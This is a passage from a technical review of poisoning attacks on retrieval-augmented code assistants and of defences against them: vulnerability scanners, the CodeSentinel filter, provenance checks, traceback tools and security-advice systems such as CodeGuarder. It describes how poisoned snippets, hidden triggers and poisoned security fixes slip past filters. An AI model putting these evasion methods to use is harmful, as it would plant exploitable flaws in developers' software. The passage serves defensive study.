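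Scanning entries at retrieval doesn't always take less computation than scanning the whole knowledge base in advance. If each prompt includes three entries, about 4,000 requests take as many scans as checking it all once. A system can avoid repeat scans by storing each result with a fingerprint of the entry's text and scanning again only when the text changes.

### What to do with a suspect snippet

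The simplest way to handle a flagged snippet is to drop it and use the next result. In Lin and colleagues' set-up, the next result would often be the fixed version of the same function, so the developer would lose nothing. Elsewhere it may be much less relevant, and every false alarm would then replace a useful example with a less useful one.

Lowering the snippet's rank is a gentler option that works when there are enough sound alternatives to fill the prompt. When an unusual task has only one or two matches, the suspect snippet still ends up in the prompt.

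Repairing the snippet would keep the useful part, but it requires working out what the missing check should do. In the file-download example, the poisoned function no longer contains the call to `securityCheck`, so a model repairing it would have to write a new path check. A bad repair could break the function or leave the flaw in place behind code that looks like a check. Deleting comments is easier, but it would have done little against CodePoisonRAG, which worked nearly as well without its false comments. Deleting them is more useful for protecting the filter if it is itself a language model, which false comments might mislead.

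The system could also leave the snippet in the prompt with a warning label, but this only helps if the model acts on the warning, which it may not do. Wu and Nita-Rotaru instructed vulnerability detectors to distrust comments. The detectors' output often noted that a comment was untrusted, yet the instruction gave little protection and sometimes made the results worse. This finding may not apply here, because those models were looking for flaws rather than writing code, and a label that identifies the flaw and the line might work better than a general warning.

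### Why a snippet is harder to check than a program

An entry in a knowledge base is often a single function without the project around it, which *SymLift* (2026) calls a context-incomplete fragment. The function may be syntactically valid but fail to compile because the types it uses are defined elsewhere. Even if it compiles, the code of the functions it calls may be missing.

Some tools fail on code fragments. *Symbolic Execution Meets Multi-LLM Orchestration* (2026) tested four Rust analysis tools on a snippet with a known vulnerability, and all four stopped with errors about missing types and produced no results. Clippy, which matches patterns in the code and copes better with fragments, had a detection rate of 35.5% on the paper's set of snippets.

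A missing caller is a deeper problem than a missing type because a function's safety can depend on the code that calls it, as with `get_invoice`. A scanner that treats all arguments as untrusted will flag many harmless helper functions, while one that flags a function only if the code shows where untrusted input enters will miss dangerous ones. Gadey and colleagues' judge took the second approach, which suited their poisoned functions.

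A team that indexes whole repositories can partly avoid this problem by scanning each project before splitting it into functions, while the callers and types are still available. It can't do this with forum answers or datasets of isolated functions. A function that is safe in its own project because its callers check the input can also become unsafe when a model copies it into a program whose callers don't.

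As with whole programs, a clean result may also mean that the scanner didn't read the code. Tang and colleagues examined 14 vulnerable cases in which Semgrep had reported nothing. In five, the scan covered different files from those in the record of the fix. In seven others, Semgrep produced diagnostic messages, for instance that it had parsed a file only partly. The remaining two had neither explanation. A filter should therefore count an entry it couldn't fully parse as unscanned rather than clean.

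Language models are the obvious alternative because they don't need code that compiles. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) reports that prompts written for particular CWE types did better than static-analysis rules on partial code. Munir and colleagues found a similar gap when they screened the code their models had generated. Of the programs that their combined detectors considered vulnerable, Bandit, a static analyser for Python, caught 21%, a simple taint check caught 32%, and a language model caught 71%. The language model was one of the combined detectors, which raised its score slightly. It caught 68% of the programs that the other detectors considered vulnerable. No person had confirmed which programs were vulnerable.

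### Most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate judge raises mostly false alarms when poisoned code is rare. Lin and colleagues tested theirs on the vulnerable and fixed versions of the functions in their dataset. For Java, 80% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable (its precision), and it flagged 76% of the vulnerable ones (its recall). The researchers also checked its verdicts on 93 generated Java programs by hand and got almost the same figures.

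The paired test had equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions. Given 100 of each, the judge would flag 76 of the vulnerable ones. If those make up 80% of its alarms, it would also flag 19 fixed functions, a false-alarm rate of about 19%.

Now suppose this judge scanned the knowledge base of Gadey and colleagues, with its 12,053 clean entries and 85 poisoned ones:

Poisoned entries flagged: 85 × 0.76 ≈ 65

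Poisoned entries missed: 85 − 65 = 20

Clean entries flagged: 12,053 × 0.19 ≈ 2,290

Only about one alarm in 36 would be for a poisoned entry, because clean entries now outnumber poisoned ones by 142 to 1. The judge is no worse than it was in the paired test. A person who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about five working weeks to find the 65 poisoned entries among the alarms. A system that dropped everything flagged would lose 19% of its clean entries.

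This is an illustration, not a measurement. For one thing, most of the entries aren't in Java, and the judge raised fewer false alarms in the other languages:

| Language | Precision | Recall | Implied false-alarm rate | Clean entries | Clean entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.86 | 0.72 | 12% | 6,956 | 815 |
| C++ | 0.83 | 0.76 | 16% | 510 | 79 |
| Java | 0.80 | 0.76 | 19% | 2,810 | 534 |
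| Python | 0.83 | 0.80 | 16% | 1,777 | 291 |

With these rates, the judge would flag about 1,720 clean entries instead of 2,290, which is still far more than the poisoned ones.

A bigger difference is that the judge was given a description of the flaw to look for. A filter would have to check for many flaws, because its operator wouldn't know which one an attacker had planted. If it checked for ten types, each with an independent 19% chance of a false alarm, it would flag 88% of the clean entries. The real figure would be lower because false alarms would overlap, but there is still a good case for limiting the filter to a few serious flaws. However, the clean entries here are all repaired versions of vulnerable functions. Ordinary code would probably trigger fewer alarms because it resembles known vulnerabilities less closely.

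The results of a scan also depend on which model judges the code. Gadey and colleagues had two models assess the same 85 programs that Qwen had written from poisoned examples. GLM-5.1 flagged 80% of them as vulnerable, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a smaller model, flagged all of them. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 may just flag nearly all code, so its higher rate doesn't show that it would be a better filter.

Scanning only what the search returns changes the number of checks but not the error rates. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are for tasks the attacker anticipated, and each of those retrieves one poisoned entry. With three entries per prompt, the Java judge would make 3,000 checks instead of 12,138. It would flag about 8 of the 10 poisoned entries and about 570 of the 2,990 clean ones. A prompt with three clean entries would have a 47% chance of losing at least one.

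Such a filter could still make the attack much less effective. If it dropped 65 of the 85 poisoned entries, and Code Llama copied the remaining 20 as readily as before, the attack's success rate would fall from 93% to about 22%. Code Llama also writes some vulnerable code without any poison, so about 38 of the 85 programs would be vulnerable in total, down from 79. Whether this reduction justifies losing a fifth of the sound examples depends on how many good alternatives the knowledge base holds.

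### Poison without a trigger

Some detectors look for unusual entries instead of security flaws. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested two of these and Semgrep on poisoned training data. The attack left each description unchanged but replaced the secure Python code with vulnerable code that did the same job. It used no trigger word or other marker that a detector could pick up. Between 5% and 20% of the 1,200 training samples were poisoned.

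Both statistical methods did badly. Spectral signatures, the search for outliers, did best on the CodeT5+ model. With 5% of the samples poisoned, it found 28% of the poisoned samples, and only 14% of the samples it flagged were poisoned. Activation clustering was erratic even when no samples were poisoned. On the same model, it flagged 61% of the clean samples in one configuration and about 1% in another.

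Semgrep did best, and Improta recommends it as a first-stage filter:

| Share of samples poisoned | Poisoned samples found | Poisoned samples missed | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 91 of 1,200 |
| 5% | 35 | 25 | 80 of 1,140 |
| 10% | 73 | 47 | 62 of 1,080 |
| 20% | 149 | 91 | 38 of 960 |

The last column falls faster than the number of clean samples, probably because the poison replaced secure code that Semgrep had been flagging by mistake. The 240 samples replaced by the last row had produced 53 of the original 91 false alarms. Their false alarm rate was 22%, compared with 4% for the other 960. So secure code that does a risky job seems to set off far more false alarms than other code. The 22% is close to the 19% implied for the judge of Lin and colleagues.

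Semgrep's results should carry over to a knowledge base fairly well, because it analyzes the code itself, regardless of how the code is used later. The test samples were also short, like many knowledge base entries. But a much smaller share of the entries would be poisoned. Even with the lower false-alarm rate of 4% and the best detection rate in the test, 62%, Semgrep would flag about 480 clean entries and 53 poisoned ones in the earlier example. About 10% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 80% when a fifth of the samples were poisoned.

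The two statistical methods were applied to small models trained on the poison, so their exact scores don't carry over to retrieved code. The reason they failed probably still applies, since a vulnerable function that closely resembles its secure version gives them little to detect in either a training set or an index. Li and colleagues had mixed results with the same two methods even on poison that contained a trigger.

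### Filters tested on retrieved code

Nobody appears to have published a test that runs a vulnerability filter on a poisoned RACG knowledge base and measures both how much poison it removes and how much worse the generated code becomes. Li and colleagues reported only how much poison was removed. Ye and colleagues had a language model check retrieved documents but didn't measure false alarms. Gadey and colleagues tested CodeGuarder, a defence from *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025). It only adds advice, so 84 of the 85 poisoned entries still reached the model.

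Even a perfect vulnerability scanner would pass the poison of HACKODE and XOXO, because it can't flag an example that has no vulnerability.

A filter for those attacks has to look for text that sways the model. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, built one that runs after retrieval and cleans the copy of the code that goes to the model, leaving the original alone. It examines comments, text strings, names and blocks of code with little connection to the rest of the program, in three steps:

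1. It looks for known warning signs, such as phrases that override instructions, invisible characters and conspicuous code that the program never uses.
2. A small model on the user's own computer measures how predictable each piece of text is. Strings of gibberish stand out because the model finds them very unlikely.
3. For the most suspicious of the remaining pieces, the filter substitutes something neutral and checks how much the small model's prediction changes. A harmless-looking name that changes the prediction a lot is probably a trigger.

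Cheng and colleagues scored the filter by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The filter averaged 0.80 over six kinds of attack, with 0.80 for XOXO and 0.85 for the nonsense strings of ShadowCode. KillBadCode, one of the tools Li and colleagues had tried, averaged 0.30. On three smaller commercial models, including GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, the filter reduced the attacks' success rates from 18–27% to 6–8%.

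Cleaning the code moderately reduced performance on one test of ordinary coding, and its effect on another is unclear. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell by 6 percentage points. On RepoBench, which tests code completion in larger projects, exact matches fell from 100% to 67%. The 100% presumably means that the researchers compared the results with those from the uncleaned code, since no model completes every line of a real project perfectly. If so, about a third of the completions changed, but not necessarily for the worse.

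The filter was weaker against attacks it hadn't prepared for. When the researchers left XOXO out while setting the alarm thresholds, its F1 score on XOXO fell from 0.80 to 0.67. An attacker who knows how the filter works can do more damage. Planting the same trigger in several places lowered a detection score from 0.82 to 0.62, because the third step replaces one piece at a time and the other copies still sway the model. (The paper calls this score F1 in one place and AUROC, a different measure, in another.)

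CodeSentinel isn't designed to catch the plainly vulnerable examples that Lin and colleagues or Gadey and colleagues planted, where the harm comes from ordinary working code. Stopping both kinds of poison would require adding a vulnerability scanner and accepting false alarms from both tools.

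## Can provenance checks keep poisoned material out?

A scanner raises false alarms because it has to assess the code itself. A provenance check only establishes who published an entry and whether anyone has changed it since, which doesn't show that the code is safe. If a vendor publishes an insecure example under its own name, the example will pass every provenance check because it is genuine.

Most provenance checks use hashes or signatures. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, so a team that records an entry's hash can detect any later change. A digital signature ties the contents to a key that only the publisher should hold. Poisoned code can be hashed and signed like any other code, so if an attacker changed the entry before the team recorded its hash, the poisoned version will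 pass the hash check every time.

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and cyber agencies from four countries, recommends signed records of who made a file and how. It adds that such a record alone isn't enough to determine whether the content is true.

### One company, three incidents

Suppose a company indexes its own repositories, the documentation of a vendor whose library it uses, and 200 public repositories. Three things then go wrong:

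- A contributor to one of the public repositories gets a change accepted that replaces the path check in a file-download function with `trim`, as in the example from Gadey and colleagues.
- An attacker takes over an account at the vendor and removes a safety check from a code sample in the documentation. The vendor notices after three days and restores the sample.
- A developer at the company copies an insecure function from a forum into an internal repository, and a colleague approves it because it works.

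| Measure | Public repository poisoned | Vendor account taken over | Employee copies a bad snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved sources | No effect, as the repository is on the list | No effect, as the vendor is on the list | No effect, as company code is on the list |
| Pinned snapshots | Keep the change out until the next update | Keep it out unless the company updates during the three days | Little effect, as the company needs its own code to be current |
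| Signed commits and releases | No effect once a maintainer signs the change | Block it if the thief can't sign | No effect, as the employee signs it |
| Review of index changes | Works if the reviewer spots the missing check | The same | The same, but one colleague has already missed it |
| 14-day delay | Works if someone finds the flaw in time | Keeps it out | Works if someone finds the flaw in time |
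| Separate indexes | Keep it out of searches of company code | The same | No effect |
| Source labels | Show the developer that the code is public | Show the vendor's name, which may reassure | Show the company's name, unless the employee recorded the forum |

### What each measure stops

An approved list would let all three changes through, because each comes from a source on the list. It would still stop outsiders who can only publish a new repository or dataset, if the list leaves it out. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, guidance from a non-profit that works on software security, recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources.

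A pinned snapshot is a fixed version of a source, identified for example by a Git commit. It keeps out changes made after the company chose that version. The NSA guidance explains that when a dataset lists web addresses instead of holding the content, anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. Buying enough domains to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Checking each download against a recorded hash would catch the change.

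Pinning doesn't help if the source is already poisoned when the company takes its snapshot, and an attacker may time the poisoning to come just before then. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, and one analysis cited in the guidance found that well-timed edits could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Both examples concern training data, but a knowledge base built from links or scheduled copies would have the same weakness.

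Requiring signed commits and releases stops an impostor who can write to a repository but can't produce a valid signature. It doesn't stop a contributor whose change a maintainer has accepted. In the vendor case, the result depends on how the vendor signs. GitHub, for instance, signs commits that a logged-in user makes through its website, so someone who stole the account could get a valid signature without the user's own key. Many documentation pages aren't signed, and the encrypted connection to the vendor's site shows only that the page came from that site.

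A person can review every change to the index before the assistant can retrieve it. A reviewer has a good chance of catching a strange package name, an instruction to an AI agent or a line of gibberish, but a missing check is much harder to see. And if each of the 200 public repositories changed ten functions a day, a reviewer who spent one minute on each function would need 33 hours to review one day's changes. The NSA guidance also warns that it's harder to defend against subtle edits that look valid to people but affect a machine, and XOXO's renamed variables fit that description.

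A delay before indexing works only if someone finds the poison before the delay ends. Fourteen days is long enough for the vendor's three-day incident, but the altered download function could go unnoticed for years because it still works. The delay also holds back security fixes, so when a public repository repairs a flaw, the company's assistant will keep retrieving the flawed version for two weeks. The company could exempt fixes from the delay, but then an attacker could describe a poisoned change as a fix.

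If company and public code are indexed separately, the assistant can search company code first and turn to public code only when it finds nothing suitable. Poisoned public code then can't outrank a suitable company function, but it can still reach a developer who is building something new to the company, which is when public examples are most useful. OWASP also recommends partitioning, though mainly to stop one group of users from seeing another group's data.

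Keeping the company's own index private may also help. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports a preliminary case study on 156,000 documents from a network security vendor. In it, simple attacks never succeeded, but attacks adapted to the collection always got their text retrieved, in first or second place. Adapting an attack is hard for outsiders who can't read the collection, but employees can still do it, and OWASP lists insiders among the possible sources of poison.

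Source labels would keep the repository, version, author and date attached to each snippet until the developer sees the result. The seven assistants that Štorek and colleagues surveyed did not show the developer who wrote each snippet. A label does not block poisoned code, but it can help a developer decide which lines to check. It can also falsely reassure them, for example when an attacker's sample carries the vendor's name.

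The employee's snippet is the hardest case because copying it gives it a new and genuine provenance, a commit that correctly shows a trusted colleague added it. The company could ask developers to record where copied code came from, or search its repositories for near-copies of public code. The NSA guidance recommends this kind of fuzzy matching, but for removing duplicates from training data.

### Why stars and downloads are a poor substitute

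Star counts are an unreliable substitute for vetting repositories because attackers can manipulate such signals, as Noma Labs warned when it disclosed the Context7 flaw. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, assume an attacker who does this to make poisoned repositories more visible. Yet they drew their training corpus from Python repositories with at least 100 stars, an example of how routinely people use stars as a filter.

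Even genuine popularity doesn't measure security, since a project can be both useful and insecure. Stars also apply to the whole repository, so a change merged this morning has the same star count as code that thousands of people have used for years. An attacker who takes over the project keeps its stars.

### Advice and evidence

OWASP and the NSA recommend most of these measures, but neither reports testing them on a retrieval system. The NSA guidance includes figures on how cheap some attacks are, but none on how well the defences work. It refers readers to SP 800-53, a catalogue of general security controls from NIST, the US standards institute.

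For data collected from the open web, the NSA recommends trusting an item only when it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This makes sense for picture captions but seems poorly suited to code, because an insecure example can appear on many sites after honest people copy it.

An approved list has been tested, though not on code. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) used a system that answers questions about UK building rules. With no defence, planting five passages per question made the system give the attacker's value for 33 of 150 questions. The defence was a filter that admitted passages only from documents whose hashes were on the approved list.

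The filter removed every unlisted document regardless of its content, as an approved list should. It caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean questions, but that result held by a margin of only 0.36 percentage points, and a variant of the set-up lost 32 points. A separate step that checked answers against their sources stopped attacks by refusing to answer 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and it lowered accuracy on clean questions by up to 74 points.

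The test also exposed a gap in the filter, which checked only the text of each document. When the system indexed a document, it also built a graph of the things the text mentioned, each with a short description. When he left a genuine amendment to the rules off the list, its wording still reached the prompt through the graph in 14 of the 16 cases where this could be measured. Poisoned material also reached the prompt this way. A code index that stores summaries or descriptions of functions could leak in the same way, so the source label has to stay attached to everything the system derives from an entry.

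This leak also explains why leaving out the amendment did no measurable harm to accuracy. The result is therefore little evidence of how much harm an incomplete list does, and for code the harm could be considerable. An assistant with a six-month-old snapshot may call functions the library has since removed or copy a pattern its maintainers have since fixed.

A smaller index can also make the remaining poison more effective, because fewer sound entries compete with it for a place in the prompt. A reasonable compromise is to keep the company's own code current and apply pinning and delays only to outside material.

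### Tracing a flaw back to its entry

Some poison will get through, so a company also needs a way to trace a discovered flaw to the entry responsible. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system that does this. Given a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported, it retrieves the five best-matching texts and asks a language model whether each one tries to induce that answer. It sets aside those that do and searches again until it has found five that don't.

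In tests with three attacks on three question-answering datasets, RAGForensics classified 97% to almost 100% of the texts correctly. It can also help show whether poison caused a wrong answer. If the system gives the same answer after the operator removes the suspect texts, the error probably came from the model. That would be useful for code, since models write many vulnerabilities without any poison.

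RAGForensics did much worse on attacks designed to make the system refuse to answer. On two datasets, it missed 79% and 87% of the texts planted by one such attack. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tried to solve this with RAGOrigin, which works in three steps:

1. It ranks the knowledge base by similarity to the question and gives the model one block of five texts at a time. It stops when half the blocks it has tried no longer reproduce the wrong answer. If the first block reproduces it and the second doesn't, the search ends with ten candidates.
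2. It scores each candidate on its similarity to the question, on how predictable the question becomes when a small model has read the candidate, and on how predictable the wrong answer becomes. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them.
3. It splits the candidates into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring group as poisoned.

On a short list of candidate texts, RAGOrigin missed fewer than 1% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean ones. In one test, a method that flagged nothing classified about 57% of the candidates correctly, so roughly four in ten were poisoned. Because RAGOrigin starts from a known bad output and checks only the candidates, it avoids most of the false alarms that a scan of the whole knowledge base would raise. Each trace took about two seconds on a server with eight graphics processors and cost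 less than a tenth of a cent.

Generated code may be harder to trace to a poisoned source than a short answer such as "Tim Cook", which a retrieved text either supports or doesn't. A secure function and its poisoned copy would both make most of the generated program more predictable, so a tracer might need to score only the flawed lines. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a system that similarly tries to narrow the search to the exact characters in a retrieved text that best explain a bad output.

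The closest test on code traced flaws to training files rather than retrieved ones. Gao and colleagues trained a code-completion model on 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. Their tool, CodeTracer, uses a language model to describe the flaw in a bad completion. It then finds the 500 files with the most similar code and uses the language model to identify which of them contain the same flaw. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files and cost $0.33 per trace. In the same tests, RAGForensics missed 24% to 89% and RAGOrigin missed 46% to 94%, though neither was designed for training data.

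In one of these tests, CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files, twice the number of poisoned ones. A person could check 60 files in an afternoon, but deleting them all automatically would be a mistake. The same method could probably search a knowledge base for vulnerable entries, but it would have trouble with HACKODE or XOXO because their poisoned entries don't contain the flaw.

All three tools depend on someone noticing the bad output and reporting it honestly. Users can easily tell that an answer about a chief executive is wrong, but a vulnerable program may run for years before anyone finds the flaw. An attacker could also send false reports to get sound entries deleted, so Gao and colleagues suggest having a person screen the reports.

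OWASP recommends keeping detailed, tamper-proof logs of retrieval. If the assistant retrieves three entries per prompt, such a log would narrow the first search for a poisoned entry to those three. The company should still check the entries ranked just below them, because another poisoned entry may move up when the first is removed. The log would also list every other request that retrieved the same entry, so the company could find and repair the programs written with it.

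## Can a model write secure code after poison has been retrieved?

Filters and provenance checks will miss some poisoned entries, so another kind of defence leaves retrieval unchanged and tries to make the model write secure code even when the prompt contains a poisoned entry. The best-tested example is CodeGuarder, which places security advice beside the retrieved code. When attackers aimed poison at specific requests, CodeGuarder cut the number of vulnerable programs by roughly a quarter to a half, depending on the model.

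### How CodeGuarder works

*Give LLMs a Security Course*, first released in April 2025, illustrates the idea with a request to GPT-4o for a C function that writes a list of tasks into a buffer. The search returns a poisoned example that uses the unbounded `sprintf`, and the model copies it. When the prompt also contains a warning about `sprintf`, the model uses the safer `snprintf` instead.

CodeGuarder finds suitable warnings in five steps:

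1. In advance, a language model reads known vulnerabilities and their fixes. For each one, it records what the code was for, what caused the flaw and how the fix works, with short code examples of the flaw and the fix. The resulting security base has about 15,000 entries, drawn from the ReposVul functions that Lin and colleagues also used.
2. When a request arrives, a language model splits it into sub-tasks. For example, "copy a string and return a pointer to the copy" involves reserving memory and copying the text, and each can go wrong in its own way.
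3. For each sub-task, a dense retriever finds the two security entries with the most similar purpose. It compares purposes because a request describes what the code should do, not which flaws it might have.
4. CodeGuarder ranks the sub-tasks by risk and keeps the top five. Each security entry has a weight, based on how common its type of flaw is in AI-written code, and a sub-task's risk is the sum of its entries' weights.
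5. The prompt then contains the request, the retrieved code, and the advice for each remaining sub-task.

The weights heavily favour memory and arithmetic errors, which made up nearly all the flaws in the study the weights come from. Null-pointer errors alone made up 40%, so a sub-task with two null-pointer entries scores 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80. SQL injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal aren't in the study's list, so they get a default weight of 0.01, and a sub-task with two such entries scores 0.02. If a request has more than five sub-tasks, advice about web flaws will often be dropped first.

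The ranking made little difference overall. With poison aimed at each request, DeepSeek-V3's vulnerability rate was 49% without CodeGuarder and 30% with it. The rate was 32% when CodeGuarder ran without only the ranking and filtering, and 36% when it also ran without splitting requests into sub-tasks.

### Results from its developers

CodeGuarder's developers tested it on CyberSecEval tasks in C, C++, Java and Python, and used the benchmark's static detector to find vulnerable programs. They followed Lin and colleagues' two scenarios. In Scenario I, the attacker knew the requests and planted five vulnerable functions for each. In Scenario II, the attacker could not see the requests and targeted the 10% most representative functions. The table shows the percentage of programs that were vulnerable, first without CodeGuarder and then with it, averaged over the four languages.

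| Model | No poison | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38 → 25 | 50 → 33 | 42 → 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40 → 22 | 49 → 30 | 42 → 24 |
| Code Llama | 40 → 30 | 48 → 35 | 37 → 29 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 39 → 30 | 51 → 37 | 38 → 30 |
| *Average* | *39 → 27* | *49 → 33* | *40 → 27* |

(The last DeepSeek-Coder-V2 figure is the average of its results for each language. The average printed in the paper doesn't match them.)

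The paper reports these improvements as 20%, 32% and 22%, which are relative increases in the share of secure programs. In percentage points, the increases were 12, 16 and 13.

Much of the improvement also occurred without poison: CodeGuarder lowered the average vulnerability rate by 12 points with a clean knowledge base, and by only 4 points more in Scenario I. The poison there added about 10 points without CodeGuarder and between 6 and 7 with it, so the advice removed roughly a third of the poison's effect. Scenario II is a weak test of resistance to poison, because its poison raised the average by less than one point even without a defence.

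The advice did not seem to stop programs from working. On MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short programming problems with tests, all four models solved slightly more problems on the first attempt with CodeGuarder than without it. CodeGuarder also helped somewhat in languages that the security base didn't cover. In Scenario I, the average vulnerability rate for C#, JavaScript, PHP and Rust fell from 57% to 48%, though Rust's fell only from 61% to 59%.

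Code Llama did best with two entries of advice for each of five sub-tasks, and its results worsened with three entries for each of nine sub-tasks. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, could use somewhat more advice.

### Against purpose-built poison

Gadey and colleagues later tested CodeGuarder against CodePoisonRAG, whose poisoned entries match both the expected task and the chosen flaw. On Code Llama, 84 of the 85 poisoned entries still reached the prompt. With CodeGuarder, the attack success rate fell from 93% to 71% on Code Llama, from 80% to 60% on DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and from 80% to 40% on Qwen 3.5 9B. The table gives the number of successful attacks without and with CodeGuarder.

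| Chosen flaw | Requests | Code Llama | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 10 | 9 → 5 | 7 → 5 | 7 → 2 |
| Cross-site scripting | 10 | 10 → 9 | 9 → 5 | 6 → 1 |
| Path traversal | 10 | 10 → 8 | 10 → 9 | 7 → 2 |
| Running user text as code | 10 | 10 → 8 | 10 → 9 | 10 → 9 |
| Reading or writing outside a buffer | 5 | 5 → 4 | 5 → 2 | 5 → 1 |
| *All ten types* | *85* | *79 → 60* | *68 → 51* | *68 → 34* |

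The advice helped about as much in this test as in the developers' own, although these results look much worse. Both tests included Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. In Scenario I, CodeGuarder reduced the number of vulnerable programs by 28% for Code Llama and 27% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Against CodePoisonRAG, it reduced the number of successful attacks by 24% and 25%, respectively. The final rates differ so much mainly because CodePoisonRAG succeeded far more often to begin with.

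The larger reduction on Qwen might mean that newer models make better use of advice. Qwen was by far the newest model in the later test, but it was also the smallest, and CodeGuarder's developers had found that CodeGuarder helped large models more than small ones. They suggested that small models are worse at following instructions. One model is weak evidence, though, and the size of the reduction depends on which model judges the programs. With GLM-5.1 as the judge, the reduction on Qwen was 50%. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2 as the judge, it was 39%, from 85 successes without CodeGuarder to 52 with it.

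The test may even have favoured the defence. CodeGuarder's developers took their poisoned code and their security advice from different datasets, because an overlap would make the poison easier to counter. Gadey and colleagues, however, made their poisoned functions from the fixed code in ReposVul, the source of CodeGuarder's original advice. If they used that advice in their test, it may have included the fixes for some of the functions they had altered.

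With CodeGuarder, the programs still resembled the poisoned functions, though their average CodeBLEU similarity fell from about 0.60 to about 0.50 across the three models. Gadey and colleagues suggest that a model may acknowledge the security concern, or add a superficial check, and still leave the vulnerable code path in place.

With the advice, the average request also used 2,236 tokens instead of 1,238 and took 9.2 seconds instead of 5.2. The answers were about three times as long, which gives developers more to read.

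### SQL injection and cross-site scripting

A plausible reason for advice to help more with SQL injection than with cross-site scripting is that SQL injection has a standard remedy, the prepared statement, which keeps the query separate from the user's text. A model advised to use prepared statements can do so almost anywhere. The right protection against cross-site scripting depends on where the text appears on the page, since text that is safe in a paragraph may be dangerous inside a script or a link.

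Only Code Llama's results fit this explanation, with four fewer successes for SQL injection and one fewer for cross-site scripting. With ten requests for each flaw, that difference could easily be chance. On Qwen, both fell by five, and on DeepSeek-Coder-V2, cross-site scripting fell by more than SQL injection. Across the three models, successes fell from 23 to 12 for SQL injection and from 25 to 15 for cross-site scripting.

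CodeGuarder's developers found a wider gap with DeepSeek-V3. Depending on the scenario, the advice prevented 79% to 100% of the general buffer errors (CWE-119), 35% to 40% of the SQL injection flaws, and 0% to 14% of the cross-site scripting flaws. The cross-site scripting result was probably low because all the cases were in JavaScript, and the security base had no JavaScript entries. There were also only three to seven of these cases in each scenario.

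### RESCUE and SEEK

Two later systems are designed to choose better advice. Their developers tested both on ordinary requests without poisoned sources, so the results show only how much advice can improve the code a model usually writes.

*RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) groups known fixes by CWE type and has a language model summarise each group into guidelines. It also cuts the code examples to the lines that matter for security, from about 90 lines to 17 on average. When a request arrives, the model writes a draft and describes what could go wrong. *RESCUE* then searches for advice using that description, the draft code and the functions the draft calls.

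RESCUE raised the share of programs that passed the CodeGuard+ benchmark's checks for both function and security by an average of about 6 percentage points across six models. Processing the examples was essential. When the researchers gave three models the raw vulnerability fixes instead, two did worse than with no advice. A team that adds unprocessed security fixes to its knowledge base may therefore gain nothing, even if none of the fixes are poisoned.

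*SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) uses the CWE catalogue to guide the search for known fixes. One agent predicts which types of flaw the request could lead to, and the system looks for fixes under those types and their subtypes. A second agent discards irrelevant results and can trigger one new prediction. If nothing relevant remains, the model gets the original request without advice. With Gemma 4 31B, the share of CodeGuard+ programs that worked and were secure rose from 65% to 77%. The process took 20 to 32 seconds. SEEK's developers, two of whom also worked on CodePoisonRAG, designed it for honest requests and did not test it on poisoned retrieval.

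### Poisoned advice

An attacker could also poison the security base. CodeGuarder's entries come from public vulnerability fixes, the kind of collection in which CodePoisonRAG's attacker would hide poisoned code. A false entry, such as one that gives `trim` as the fix for path traversal, could be especially harmful because the model would receive it as security guidance.

Neither test of CodeGuarder measured this risk, because both put the poison only among the code examples. A single false fix might have less effect on RESCUE's summaries, since each guideline draws on many cases. But RESCUE also gives the model an individual code example, which could still be poisoned.

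A small knowledge base of security fixes is easier to protect. RESCUE used 704 fixes and SEEK used 964. A specialist who spent five minutes on each of RESCUE's fixes could check them all in about 59 hours. A team could then keep the reviewed version and rarely update it, because advice about common flaws changes more slowly than code does.

### Choosing examples at random

Lin and colleagues suggested choosing at random among several good matches, but did not test it. The benefit depends on where the poison ranks. Suppose the system picks three of the ten best matches at random, and one of the ten is poisoned. The poisoned entry then enters the prompt 30% of the time. This is a large improvement if the entry ranks in the top three, as every CodePoisonRAG entry did for its own request, because a system that always took the top three would include it every time. If the entry ranks eighth, choosing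 at random raises its chance of entering the prompt from zero to 30%.

For m poisoned entries among the n best matches, of which the system picks k, the chance that at least one enters the prompt is:

P = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An attacker who gets five entries into the top ten instead of one raises P from 30% to 92%, so random choice works best against attackers who plant only one entry per task.

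It also leaves out the best sound example as often as the poisoned one. If the knowledge base has one function that does exactly what the developer wants, that function would reach the prompt only 30% of the time. The developer would then lose much of the benefit of retrieval, unless the other matches were nearly as good.

### Comparing several sources

A system could instead write a separate draft from each retrieved example and compare them. If two drafts check a file path before opening it and the third doesn't, the difference points to the missing check.

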